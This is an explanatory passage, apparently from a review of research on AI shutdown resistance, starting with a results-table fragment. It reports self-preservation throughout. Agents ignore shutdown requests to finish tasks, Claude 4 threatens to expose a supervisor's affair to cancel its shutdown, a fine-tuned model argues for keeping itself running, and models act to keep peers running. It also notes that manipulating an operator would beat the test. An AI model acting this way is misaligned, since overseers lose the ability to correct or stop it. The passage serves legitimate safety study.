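| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

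Without the check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to be the easiest for an outsider to stop. Doubt about the source doesn't explain every refusal. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed the request was authentic. In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses in those sessions, the agent put the task first, and in others it cited work that was nearly finished. Biyani and colleagues caution that these stated reasons don't establish why an agent behaved as it did.

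AUP would not necessarily improve these figures. In Turner's corridor, a person presses the switch, and the agent shuts down unless it interferes. Palisade's maths test is similar, but a script shuts the agent down. In *ShutdownMod*, by contrast, the agent receives a message and must shut itself down. If nothing happens when it ignores the message, obeying incurs the full penalty for self-shutdown. The agent could idle without penalty, but AUP gives it no reason to idle rather than work. To get the result in Turner's theorems, designers would have to back the message with a switch that works without the agent's cooperation.

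Biyani and colleagues also don't test whether an agent would try to stop people from making the request. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. In 2025, Anthropic tested something closer to this by giving Claude 4 fictional emails that revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

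### Goals acquired in training

All the goals in *ShutdownMod* come from the task the agent is given. A goal that a model acquired in training might produce more resistance to shutdown, and clearer instructions might be less effective at removing that resistance.

Training can make a model argue for its own continued operation even without a reward function. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on example answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, the model worked as a university help-desk assistant during a change of account systems. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model recommended keeping itself available and cited the knowledge it had built up. A judge rated this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though the model neither refused a request nor deceived anyone.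 An AUP penalty is subtracted from a reward, so a designer could not have applied one to this training.

Such a disposition is hard to distinguish from a reasonable judgement about the work. Migliarini and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by asking models to decide on a software upgrade, once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement. *Existential Indifference* explains that they inferred a bias if a model invented switching costs when it was the system in use but dismissed the same costs when it was the replacement. Even a consistent preference is limited evidence. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which studies a model's choices between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios, cautions that choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

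In University of California research on "peer preservation", models also acted to keep other models running (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggested that this might reflect a general aversion to harming other agents, or patterns learned from human data. AUP would penalise such behaviour only if it changed what the protecting agent could attain.
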